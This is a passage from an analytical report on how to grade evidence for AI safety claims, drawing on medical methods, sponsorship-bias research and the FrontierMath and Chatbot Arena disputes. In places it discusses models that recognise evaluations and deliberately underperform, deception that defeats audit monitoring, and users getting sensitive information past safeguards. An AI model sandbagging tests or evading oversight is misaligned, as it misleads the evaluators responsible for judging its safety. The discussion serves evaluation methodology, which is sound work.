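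The claim also needs to name its outcome. "Little help" fairly describes AI's effect on how many people finished the core tasks, but not its effect on growing cells, where the estimate is roughly 135 more successes per 1,000 with AI, which is above the middle threshold.

### "Today's models give no dangerous help to anyone"

A reader could easily slide from the first claim to this one, and nearly every word of it goes beyond what the trial studied.

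The most obvious problem is the word "today's", because the participants used models from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they cope better with badly written questions. Hong and colleagues had suggested that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which text conveys poorly. Better models would change little if that were the whole explanation, but if bad advice was a large part of it, the trial's result is already out of date. Like the laboratory tests on the omicron variant, the reanalysis can't replace a new trial, but it gives a specific reason to doubt that the old one still applies.

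"Anyone" includes experts, and the trial had none. The effect on experts could be smaller, because they need less help than novices, or larger, because they are better at spotting bad advice and asking the right follow-up question. This is less of a problem in drug trials, where differences between patients seldom change a drug's relative effect much. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. This is a developer's judgement rather than a trial result, but it deserves some weight because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

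The trial measured success at practice tasks, not the harm in the world that "dangerous" refers to. Its participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous process. The trial's main outcome is therefore a surrogate for harm, though a much better one than the test scores developers usually report. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. Novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores existed.

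The laboratory trial used some of the same models but found nothing like a fourfold effect. The study by Zhang and colleagues is weaker because it had only 57 participants, and ten of them alternated between the two conditions in a fixed pattern rather than at random. But the results probably differ mainly because answering a question about laboratory work is different from doing it. Experts and skilled forecasters also expected the AI group to do better than it did. Before the results came out, they predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group.

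Even the word "models" is ambiguous, because the trial used models without filters, whereas the public uses products that have them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. A claim about Fable 5.1 therefore gives little information about Mythos 5.1. Safeguards also do not guarantee safety, since 89.6% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite them.

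If the trial were the only evidence, a panel would lower its rating by one level for imprecision and at least two for indirectness, leaving it at very low. The panel would have to write that it was very uncertain whether the claim was true. Given Anthropic's judgement as well, it should reject the claim for models without safeguards.

### What 300 clean results can support

Evaluators more often have a simpler kind of evidence. Suppose a tester sends a model 300 requests that it ought to refuse, and it refuses all of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

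$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 prompts the bound is 1%. Medical statisticians use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect.

At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of up to 1% could mean as many as 100,000 failures a day. To lower that bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million clean results. These figures assume that every use resembles the test prompts, but most people don't ask a chatbot for anything dangerous. If only one use in 1,000 resembles them, the bound of 100,000 drops to 100. An endorsing body therefore needs to know how people use the model, and usually only the developer has that information. Attackers also differ from a random sample of users, because they keep trying until something works and can then reuse it or share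 it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the model's failure rate is either *p*ᵤ, which would be unacceptable, or a lower rate *p*ₛ, which would be acceptable. A clean run multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Suppose someone considers two possible failure rates equally likely and runs a test of 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run, meaning one with no failures, cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts that probability only to about 44%. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are good enough for common kinds of failure but fall short by orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. At the higher pair of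 rates, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, which counts against the view that such tests are worthless.

A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a test with more prompts. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. These percentages are illustrative. To use the method on a real attack, a tester would have to know how often it succeeds against models already known to be safe or unsafe, and such models are hard to find for catastrophic risks.

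Both calculations assume independent trials, and test prompts often aren't independent. Suppose the 300 prompts are really 30 requests, each worded in ten ways. A model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the other nine. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of prompts in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With perfect correlation, the 300 prompts are worth only 30. The bound rises from 1% to 10%, or from 100,000 to a million failures at ten million uses a day. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 55, and the bound is about 5.5%.

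The tester can't estimate the correlation from the clean run, because 300 identical results contain no variation. The tester can, however, run the same prompts on an older or weaker model that fails some of them and see whether its failures cluster. A developer that reports "0 of 300" should at least report how many distinct requests the 300 contained.

### Where the medical method fits badly

GRADE can treat a replaced model as indirectness, just as it treated the change of virus. But good trials rarely become obsolete within months in medicine, whereas in AI this happens all the time. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), counted four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. Participants received two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through, so the treatment wasn't constant. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and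 the results came out six months after the last session.

The same author proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quick tests that developers run on each new model still predict anything. This is a sensible use of an expensive method, and it resembles how medicine uses a few long trials to establish whether a surrogate outcome can be trusted. The author admits that it works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models that anyone can download. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) goes further by making the decay of evidence over time a central part of any assessment. A rating of AI evidence would need something like an expiry date.

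A second difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Medicine has no good parallel, because a drug works the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model behaves well throughout because it infers that it is being tested, all 300 results depend on that one inference. The effective sample size in the formula above is then 1, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%. GRADE reviewers would presumably count this under risk of bias, but they normally judge that from a study's methods, and a description of the methods won't show whether the model recognised the test.

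Rare catastrophes pose a different problem, because reviewers need a baseline risk to calculate an absolute effect, and nobody has a reliable one for outbreaks that people cause with engineered viruses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* tried to make up for the missing data with forecasters' judgement. The forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold improvement with AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. This forecast is a useful record of what informed people think, but it would rate very low as evidence about outbreaks because no data exist to check it against.

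A very low rating does not mean that a risk is small, and assuming that it does could be an endorsing body's worst mistake. As the testosterone example showed, GRADE allows a strong recommendation against a treatment on low-certainty evidence of catastrophic harm. An endorsing body could reason in the same way about a model, but only if it had some evidence of harm, as that panel did. If a lack of evidence of safety were enough, the exception would justify blocking every new technology. Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5 would probably count as some evidence, but a critic's bare assertion that a model might be dangerous would not.

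Private data undermine the method most directly, because GRADE assumes that raters can see the studies. Researchers could find 22 unpublished antidepressant trials because drug companies had registered them with a regulator. No comparable register covers the tests that AI developers run internally. An outsider who reads about five evaluations that found no problems can't tell whether the developer ran five or fifty. Even when an outside evaluator sees more, the developer may remove part of the evaluator's report, as happened with a METR assessment of Anthropic. An endorsing body could then rate publication bias as "strongly suspected" almost every time, which would often be right but wouldn't separate careful developers from careless ones.

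### Safety cases, assurance levels and reporting standards

AI has borrowed other ways of organising these judgements from engineering, auditing and medicine itself. Each rates something different.

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers developed the method for fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that its model cannot help someone produce a dangerous virus. The evidence might be a laboratory trial in which novices with full access to the model failed to finish simplified tasks, and the argument would be that novices who can't finish those tasks can't finish the harder real ones.

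Writing the argument out makes its gaps easy to see. It covers novices but not experts, and it needs a claim that the trial's models are as capable as the one on sale. A GRADE rating of the trial would be lower for both reasons, but it wouldn't list what the argument is missing. A safety case, however, has no standard scale for the strength of the evidence under each claim. Its diagram can look neat even if a claim depends on a study with nine successes, and the developer, who wants the model approved, usually draws the diagram.

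Lee and colleagues also explain why the method works less well for AI than for aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Often there is no certified standard to compare a model with, so developers argue instead that it is "no worse than" some existing system. And if a company builds a product on another firm's model, that model may change without notice, so the company's safety case no longer describes the product it sells.

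*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit by how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor works from | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, company documents and statements | Any intentional concealment; practice that differs from the documents |
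| 2: moderate | Months or more | Deeper access to models, repeats of some company tests, staff interviews | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to models, data and decisions, with constant monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

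Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable immediately and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in a growing market for audits. Brundage and colleagues are still candid about how little the lowest level can detect.

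The levels fill the gap that private data leave in GRADE by showing how much the auditor could see, but they don't rate what the auditor found. An auditor with years of full access who relied on 300 independent clean prompts would get the same 1% bound as anyone else. A level 1 auditor who gets a model to do something dangerous in the first week has still disproved a safety claim. A high level therefore makes a reassuring conclusion more believable but matters much less for an alarming one.

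Reporting standards list what researchers should include when they write up a study. In medicine, CONSORT does this for randomised trials, and its extension CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for trials of clinical AI, such as which version of the system the doctors used. STREAM covers evaluations of AI models and initially focuses on chemical and biological threats, but it excludes trials with human participants, so it wouldn't apply to the study by Hong and colleagues. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) aims to fill that gap with 33 guidelines. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds a developer's recommendations, which the company hopes will inform future standards for the people who evaluate it.

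Good reporting lets a reader rate a study, but a researcher could describe a biased test clearly enough to satisfy every item on a checklist. The 33 guidelines are also intended for judging existing studies. They include keeping the same model versions throughout a trial, which Hong and colleagues did not do. They also set a P value threshold of 0.005 for novel claims of cause and effect, which is much stricter than usual. The laboratory trial's best result for AI had a P value of 0.025, five times that threshold. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others.

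In safety work, this strictness protects against false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real danger. For a claim that a model is harmless, it is more useful to require enough participants to detect an important effect, and the trial had too few.

### Attempts to adapt GRADE to AI

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of GRADE for AI safety claims. The closest attempt, *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), reviews 2,289 studies of systems that save computing power by sending each input only to the models or components it needs. It applies GRADE's five reasons for rating down to the findings. Descriptive findings start at high certainty. Claims that one approach performs better than another, which the field relies on, start at low because researchers chose their own points of comparison, and all of them end at low or very low. Safety evaluations often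 have the same weakness, since the researchers who run them also choose what to compare against.

Two other proposals share some of GRADE's aims without using it. *AgentStripes* (2026) scores AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, on 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and gives each score a separate evidence level. The level follows automatically from where the evidence was found, which should reduce disagreement between raters. An agent can score 3 for a strong safeguard that appears only in its documentation, but the evidence level will be low, and anyone comparing products can see both. GRADE separates certainty from the strength of a recommendation for much the same reason.

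*The Gold in Bias* (2026) observes that AI verification has no accepted ranking of evidence by strength and proposes two ladders, one for internal validity (whether a study supports its own conclusion) and one for external validity (whether the conclusion holds elsewhere). Separate ladders would have helped with the laboratory trial, which has strong internal validity and weak external validity for any claim about current models. But the ladders rank evidence largely by the type of method that produced it, as the Canadian task force did in 1979. They would share the flaw of the task force's scale if they automatically ranked a careless test in a realistic setting above a careful benchmark test.

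## Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies

GRADE, safety cases and evidence ladders all rely on someone inspecting a study's methods. Experience in medicine suggests inspection isn't enough. When a drug's manufacturer pays for a trial, the trial is more likely to favor the drug, even if its methods look just as good. Researchers call this sponsorship bias.

### The Cochrane review

The standard reference is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017). They collected 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Cochrane's website still showed the 2017 version in August 2026.

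| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

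The first ratio, 1.27, means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked (an invented figure), about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as moderate quality. That is generous by GRADE's usual rules, because the evidence is observational and the ratio is far too small to justify rating it up.

Sponsored studies are at least as well conducted as independent ones on the standard measures. The two groups did equally well at assigning patients at random, concealing the next assignment from staff, keeping track of patients and reporting their planned outcomes, and sponsored studies were better at blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias which standard risk-of-bias assessments can't explain.

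An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), had similar findings. Of the 13 studies it covered that analysed methods, none reported that industry research was of poorer quality. The gap in outcomes between sponsored and independent studies was larger, with an odds ratio of 4.05 (interval 2.98 to 5.51), but an odds ratio above 1 is noticeably larger than the matching risk ratio when the outcome is common. If half of the independent studies favored the product, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that about 80% of the sponsored ones did, a risk ratio of 1.6.

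The pattern isn't universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery; five found an association and six did not. But the pattern does extend beyond drug research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among studies that tested a drink's effect on people, none of the 16 funded solely by industry had an unfavorable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding.

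Two of the ratios in the table bear directly on endorsing bodies. The ratio for harms is the closest to a safety claim, but it is also the least certain. It rests on four papers, and its interval ranges from a large bias against the sponsor's product to a very large one in its favor. The ratio for agreement suggests that sponsors' conclusions tend to go further than their data. A related Cochrane review found the same problem in systematic reviews. Those whose authors had financial conflicts reached favorable conclusions about twice as often as other reviews (risk ratio 1.98, interval 1.26 to 3.11). There was no evidence that their results differed, although only two studies had compared them. The difference in conclusions is the more worrying finding for an endorsing body, because it mostly produces conclusions.

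### How a well-run trial can favor its sponsor

A sponsor can influence a study at many points, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the final report, according to Lundh's team in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Suppose, for example, that a new painkiller relieves pain in 50% of patients, an older drug in 52%, and a placebo in 35%.

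A company that sponsors a drug trial first chooses what to compare its drug with. The drug will look good against a placebo, and the result will be true, but a doctor can't learn from it that an older drug is at least as good. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A placebo comparison isn't suspicious in itself, since regulators often want one, but it becomes a problem when nobody also compares the drug with the older one.

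If the company does test its drug against the older one, it has to choose the doses. A low dose of the older drug would relieve fewer patients, and a high dose would give more of them side effects. Either dose might be within the range that doctors normally prescribe.

Next come the outcomes. Pain can be measured on several scales and at several times, and a trial of a useless drug will produce some good-looking numbers by luck. If the researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes and test each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one comes out significantly in the drug's favor is

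$$1-(1-0.025)^{10}\approx 22\%$$

A protocol that names the main outcome in advance prevents this if the researchers follow it. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* points to discrepancies between the protocols and published reports of company-sponsored trials, and cites research on internal company documents about the drug gabapentin.

The analysis leaves more room for choice. Suppose 100 patients take the new painkiller, 20 stop because of side effects, and 50 of the remaining 80 get relief. The success rate is 50% if the analysts count everyone who started and 62.5% if they count only those who finished.

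Finally, the company decides which trials to publish and how to word the conclusions. It may run three trials and publish only the one with the best result, or describe a small benefit as an important advance.

A reviewer who checks the published trial for randomisation and blinding would find nothing wrong. Under GRADE, the choice of comparator counts as indirectness and the missing trials count as publication bias, and neither is covered by a risk-of-bias assessment. The wording of the conclusions doesn't affect the rating.

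### The missing antidepressant trials

Publication is the step with the best evidence, because US drug companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for approval. Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files for *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), which covered the 74 trials mentioned earlier, involving 12 drugs and 12,564 patients. Of the published trials, 94% looked positive, but the FDA judged 51% of all 74 to be positive.

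Turner's team also measured how much this changed the drugs' apparent benefit by pooling the results twice, once from the journals and once from the FDA's files. The average effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the files, and the difference ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Even doctors who read the journals carefully would have overestimated the benefit of every drug, though this doesn't show that the drugs were useless, since all 12 had been approved. The files don't show who was responsible. Sponsors and authors may not have submitted the disappointing trials, or journals may have rejected them.

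Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the agency approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). They inflated the drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standardised scale, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs.

The averages hide large differences between drugs. Two of the four drugs accounted for all eight negative trials that were unpublished or misleadingly reported. For one of them, vilazodone, the FDA's files contained two positive trials and five negative ones, but journals published only the positive ones. The five unpublished trials also have no number in a public trial registry, so a reviewer without access to the FDA's files might never have known they existed. Journals reported every trial of the other two drugs accurately.

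### Do sponsors simply back better drugs?

At least part of the gap may come from how companies choose which trials to run. A late-stage clinical trial costs $35 million on average, so a company has good reason to run only the trials it expects to succeed. If it can predict success with any accuracy, its trials will have more favorable results than independent ones, even without bias. The comparisons in the Cochrane review can't rule this out, because sponsored and independent trials often test different drugs.

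*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. Companies often test their drugs against a competitor's, and the competitor or a university may run the same comparison. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, and in one of the three trials with other funding.

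Oostrom collected all the available double-blind trials of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics and compared results for the same drug against the same competitors, with and without the involvement of the drug's manufacturer or marketer. With that involvement, a drug appeared 49% more effective, was 43% more likely to show a statistically significant improvement, and was 73% more likely to be the best drug in its trial.

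Oostrom found that drug companies do test better drugs, so the innocent explanation is partly right. But they also choose weaker drugs for comparison, and the 49% effect remains when the drug and its comparator are both held constant. Doses, trial lengths and kinds of patients were similar whoever paid, and adjusting for them barely changed the effect. Most of it came from which trials were published. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller for trials registered in advance.

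This is the best evidence that sponsorship itself changes what doctors read, but it covers only psychiatric drugs, where the outcome is usually a score on a rating scale. The data also can't show unrecorded features of a trial, such as how staff chose patients or encouraged them to stay. Researchers have run experiments that change who pays, and these give better evidence of cause.

### Should funding count as a flaw in its own right?

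Reviewers can't see all of these mechanisms, so some methodologists want them to mark a trial down simply because industry paid for it. Lisa Bero, the senior author of the Cochrane review, has argued that funding should be a standard item in Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool because it fits the definition of bias and there is empirical evidence of its effect. Bero adds that leaving funding out makes sense only if reviewers can identify and measure every way a sponsor might influence a trial.

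Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, argued the opposing case at a Cochrane meeting in Quebec City, noting that industry trials tend to be run by highly skilled and experienced professionals. Rating every such trial at high risk of bias would therefore penalise some of the best-conducted trials in medicine, along with the sponsors who publish everything.

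Cochrane left funding out of the tool but covers it in a handbook chapter, *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies*, which deals with how funding may affect a study's design, conduct and reporting. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)* suggests a compromise in which reviewers analyse studies separately by source of funding and check whether the results differ. Reviewers can only do this if they record who funded each study, and many haven't. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* found that 2 of 29 meta-analyses in leading journals reported the funding of their trials in 2009. In 2017 and 2018, 13 of 29 did.

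Oostrom's results favor the middle way. If most of the bias comes from which trials get published, marking down each published trial penalizes trials that may be sound. The Effexor trials may all have been sound, with the bias coming from which of them a reader could find. Reviewers can account for this when they rate the whole body of evidence, for example by being suspicious of small industry-funded studies, as under Core GRADE. Bero's argument is stronger where reviewers cannot find out what is missing, as is usually the case when they judge an AI developer's own tests.

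### The same choices in AI safety tests

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they design, run or interpret tests of their own models, and that outside evaluators can have one too if they depend on those companies for work. An AI developer testing its own model makes much the same choices as the company with the painkiller.

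| A drug company chooses | An AI developer chooses | A choice that would make a model look safer |
|---|---|---|
| The comparator | The model version | Test an early version, or only the one with safeguards |
| The dose | The elicitation effort | Allow the model one attempt and no tools |
| The outcomes | The test set | Use requests that the model already refuses |
| The analysis | The threshold for danger | Set it after seeing the scores |
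| Which trials to publish | Which results to publish | Leave out the tests that went badly |

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show what it can do, such as rewording prompts, connecting it to software tools or letting it try again. It can greatly change a result. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. A developer could truthfully report either number. Thorough elicitation also takes time and skilled staff, so a developer that saves effort on it may unintentionally underestimate a model's dangerous abilities.

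The choice of test set matters because models that do well on one safety test often do badly on another. *DeepSight* (2026) scored 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk. The overall scores differed by about 13 percentage points, but eight models came first on at least one kind of risk, and none came first on more than two. The developer of any of these eight models could advertise it as the safest of the 14 by choosing a test on which it came first.

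The threshold can matter as much as the data, as it did in the laboratory trial of AI help for novices. A developer who sets a threshold in advance and publishes it is not free to choose a convenient one later.

None of this proves that developers make these choices in their own favor. The two best-documented disputes over AI testing concern models' capabilities, and neither involved a safety claim.

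### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The problems were new and unpublished, so a model should not have seen the answers during training. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had solved less than 2%.

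On the day of the announcement, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that contributors had believed the questions and answers would stay fully private. The contractor also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems to check its models during development. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

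Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except that it would receive only the problems for a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it couldn't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch had failed to tell its contributors that an AI company was paying, though the contract did not prevent it from doing so. It promised to disclose funding and data access from the start in future.

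Access was a bigger problem than money here. A developer that holds the answers could train a model on them. Less blatantly, it could use the problems to choose between several versions of a model, which would raise the score without teaching the model any particular answer. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally, as bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noted. None of the critics produced evidence that OpenAI had broken the promise, but outsiders had no way to check. People want to be able to check a score of 25% when the previous best was 2%.

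The 50 withheld problems were meant to provide that check, though they did not yet exist when o3's score came out. They would catch only gross inflation, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 37%, and a model whose true score was 15% could easily get that result. Withholding problems may also have side effects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers and 13 benchmarks. Keeping test questions private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few. The simulation can suggest what to look for in the real market but isn't evidence of what happens there.

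### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The other dispute is about which results the public sees. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, uses the votes to score each model and publishes a ranking that companies and journalists follow closely.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model before releasing one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The scores of the dropped versions stayed private, much as if a drug company had run 27 trials and published one.

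Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If the scores vary by chance with a standard error of *σ*, the best of *N* equally good versions will on average exceed the true score by

$$c_N\,\sigma,\qquad c_2\approx0.56,\quad c_{10}\approx1.54,\quad c_{27}\approx2.0$$

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average, and the best of 27 would gain about 22. Real versions differ, which increases the gain. Two variants of another model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

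LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. LMArena said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It noted that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also argued that the advantage fades because a released model keeps collecting fresh votes. LMArena estimated that a developer who tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would keep shrinking towards zero.

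LMArena has the stronger argument about how much private testing raises scores. Private testing added many more points in a simulation by Singh and colleagues, but that result depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary. Their paper also reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena is also right that private testing helps a developer find its best model, and if that model really is better, its higher score is not misleading.

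The overlapping margins do not answer the criticism, which is that a developer testing two identical copies can discard the unlucky score and keep the lucky one. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public answers did not address this. Private testing also gives developers more data, an advantage that fresh votes do not remove. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions instead of one, the share of users' questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so the gain may not carry over to the Arena.

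Both sides had an interest in the outcome. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed that their experience there had prompted the study. LMArena was defending its product and its relations with the developers who supply it with models.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. LMArena's policy of May 2025 is milder. If a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena labels the released model's score "provisional" until it has received 2,000 fresh votes. The scores of dropped versions still go only to the developer. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the public ranking, which lets outsiders reproduce the ranking but not see what is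 missing from it.

### The missing comparison for safety results

Nobody appears to have published a study that systematically compares developers' reported safety results with independent measurements of the same models. An obscure one may exist, but there seems to be nothing like the 75 papers that Lundh and colleagues could draw on. It is therefore unknown whether sponsorship bias exists in AI safety testing or how large it is.

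The figures from medicine can't fill the gap. A drug company wants its product to score high, as does a developer that enters a mathematics benchmark, but a developer that tests for dangerous abilities usually wants a low score. A half-hearted attempt to elicit those abilities would help it get one, whereas choosing the best of 27 versions would not help much. The nearest equivalent in medicine is the reporting of harms, where the evidence on sponsorship is weakest.

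Oostrom's design would suit the problem well, since two organisations can test the same model just as two funders can test the same pair of drugs. Each comparison would need an independent score, like those in *DeepSight*, and a score from the developer, with enough detail about the model version, the prompts and the number of attempts. Without that detail, a gap between the two scores might only reflect different test settings. Some of this work may happen anyway, because auditors would repeat some of a company's own tests under the second assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose. If auditors published both sets of scores, including the ones that matched, researchers could start to measure the bias.

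## Experiments on who pays the judge and on disclosure

Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs under different funders, but the funders had decided which trials to run. Testing whether a verdict depends on who pays for it requires changing who pays. Four economists did this in western India with the auditors who measure factory pollution.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory picks and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

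As safeguards, the regulator certified auditors and reviewed their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

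Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
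- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

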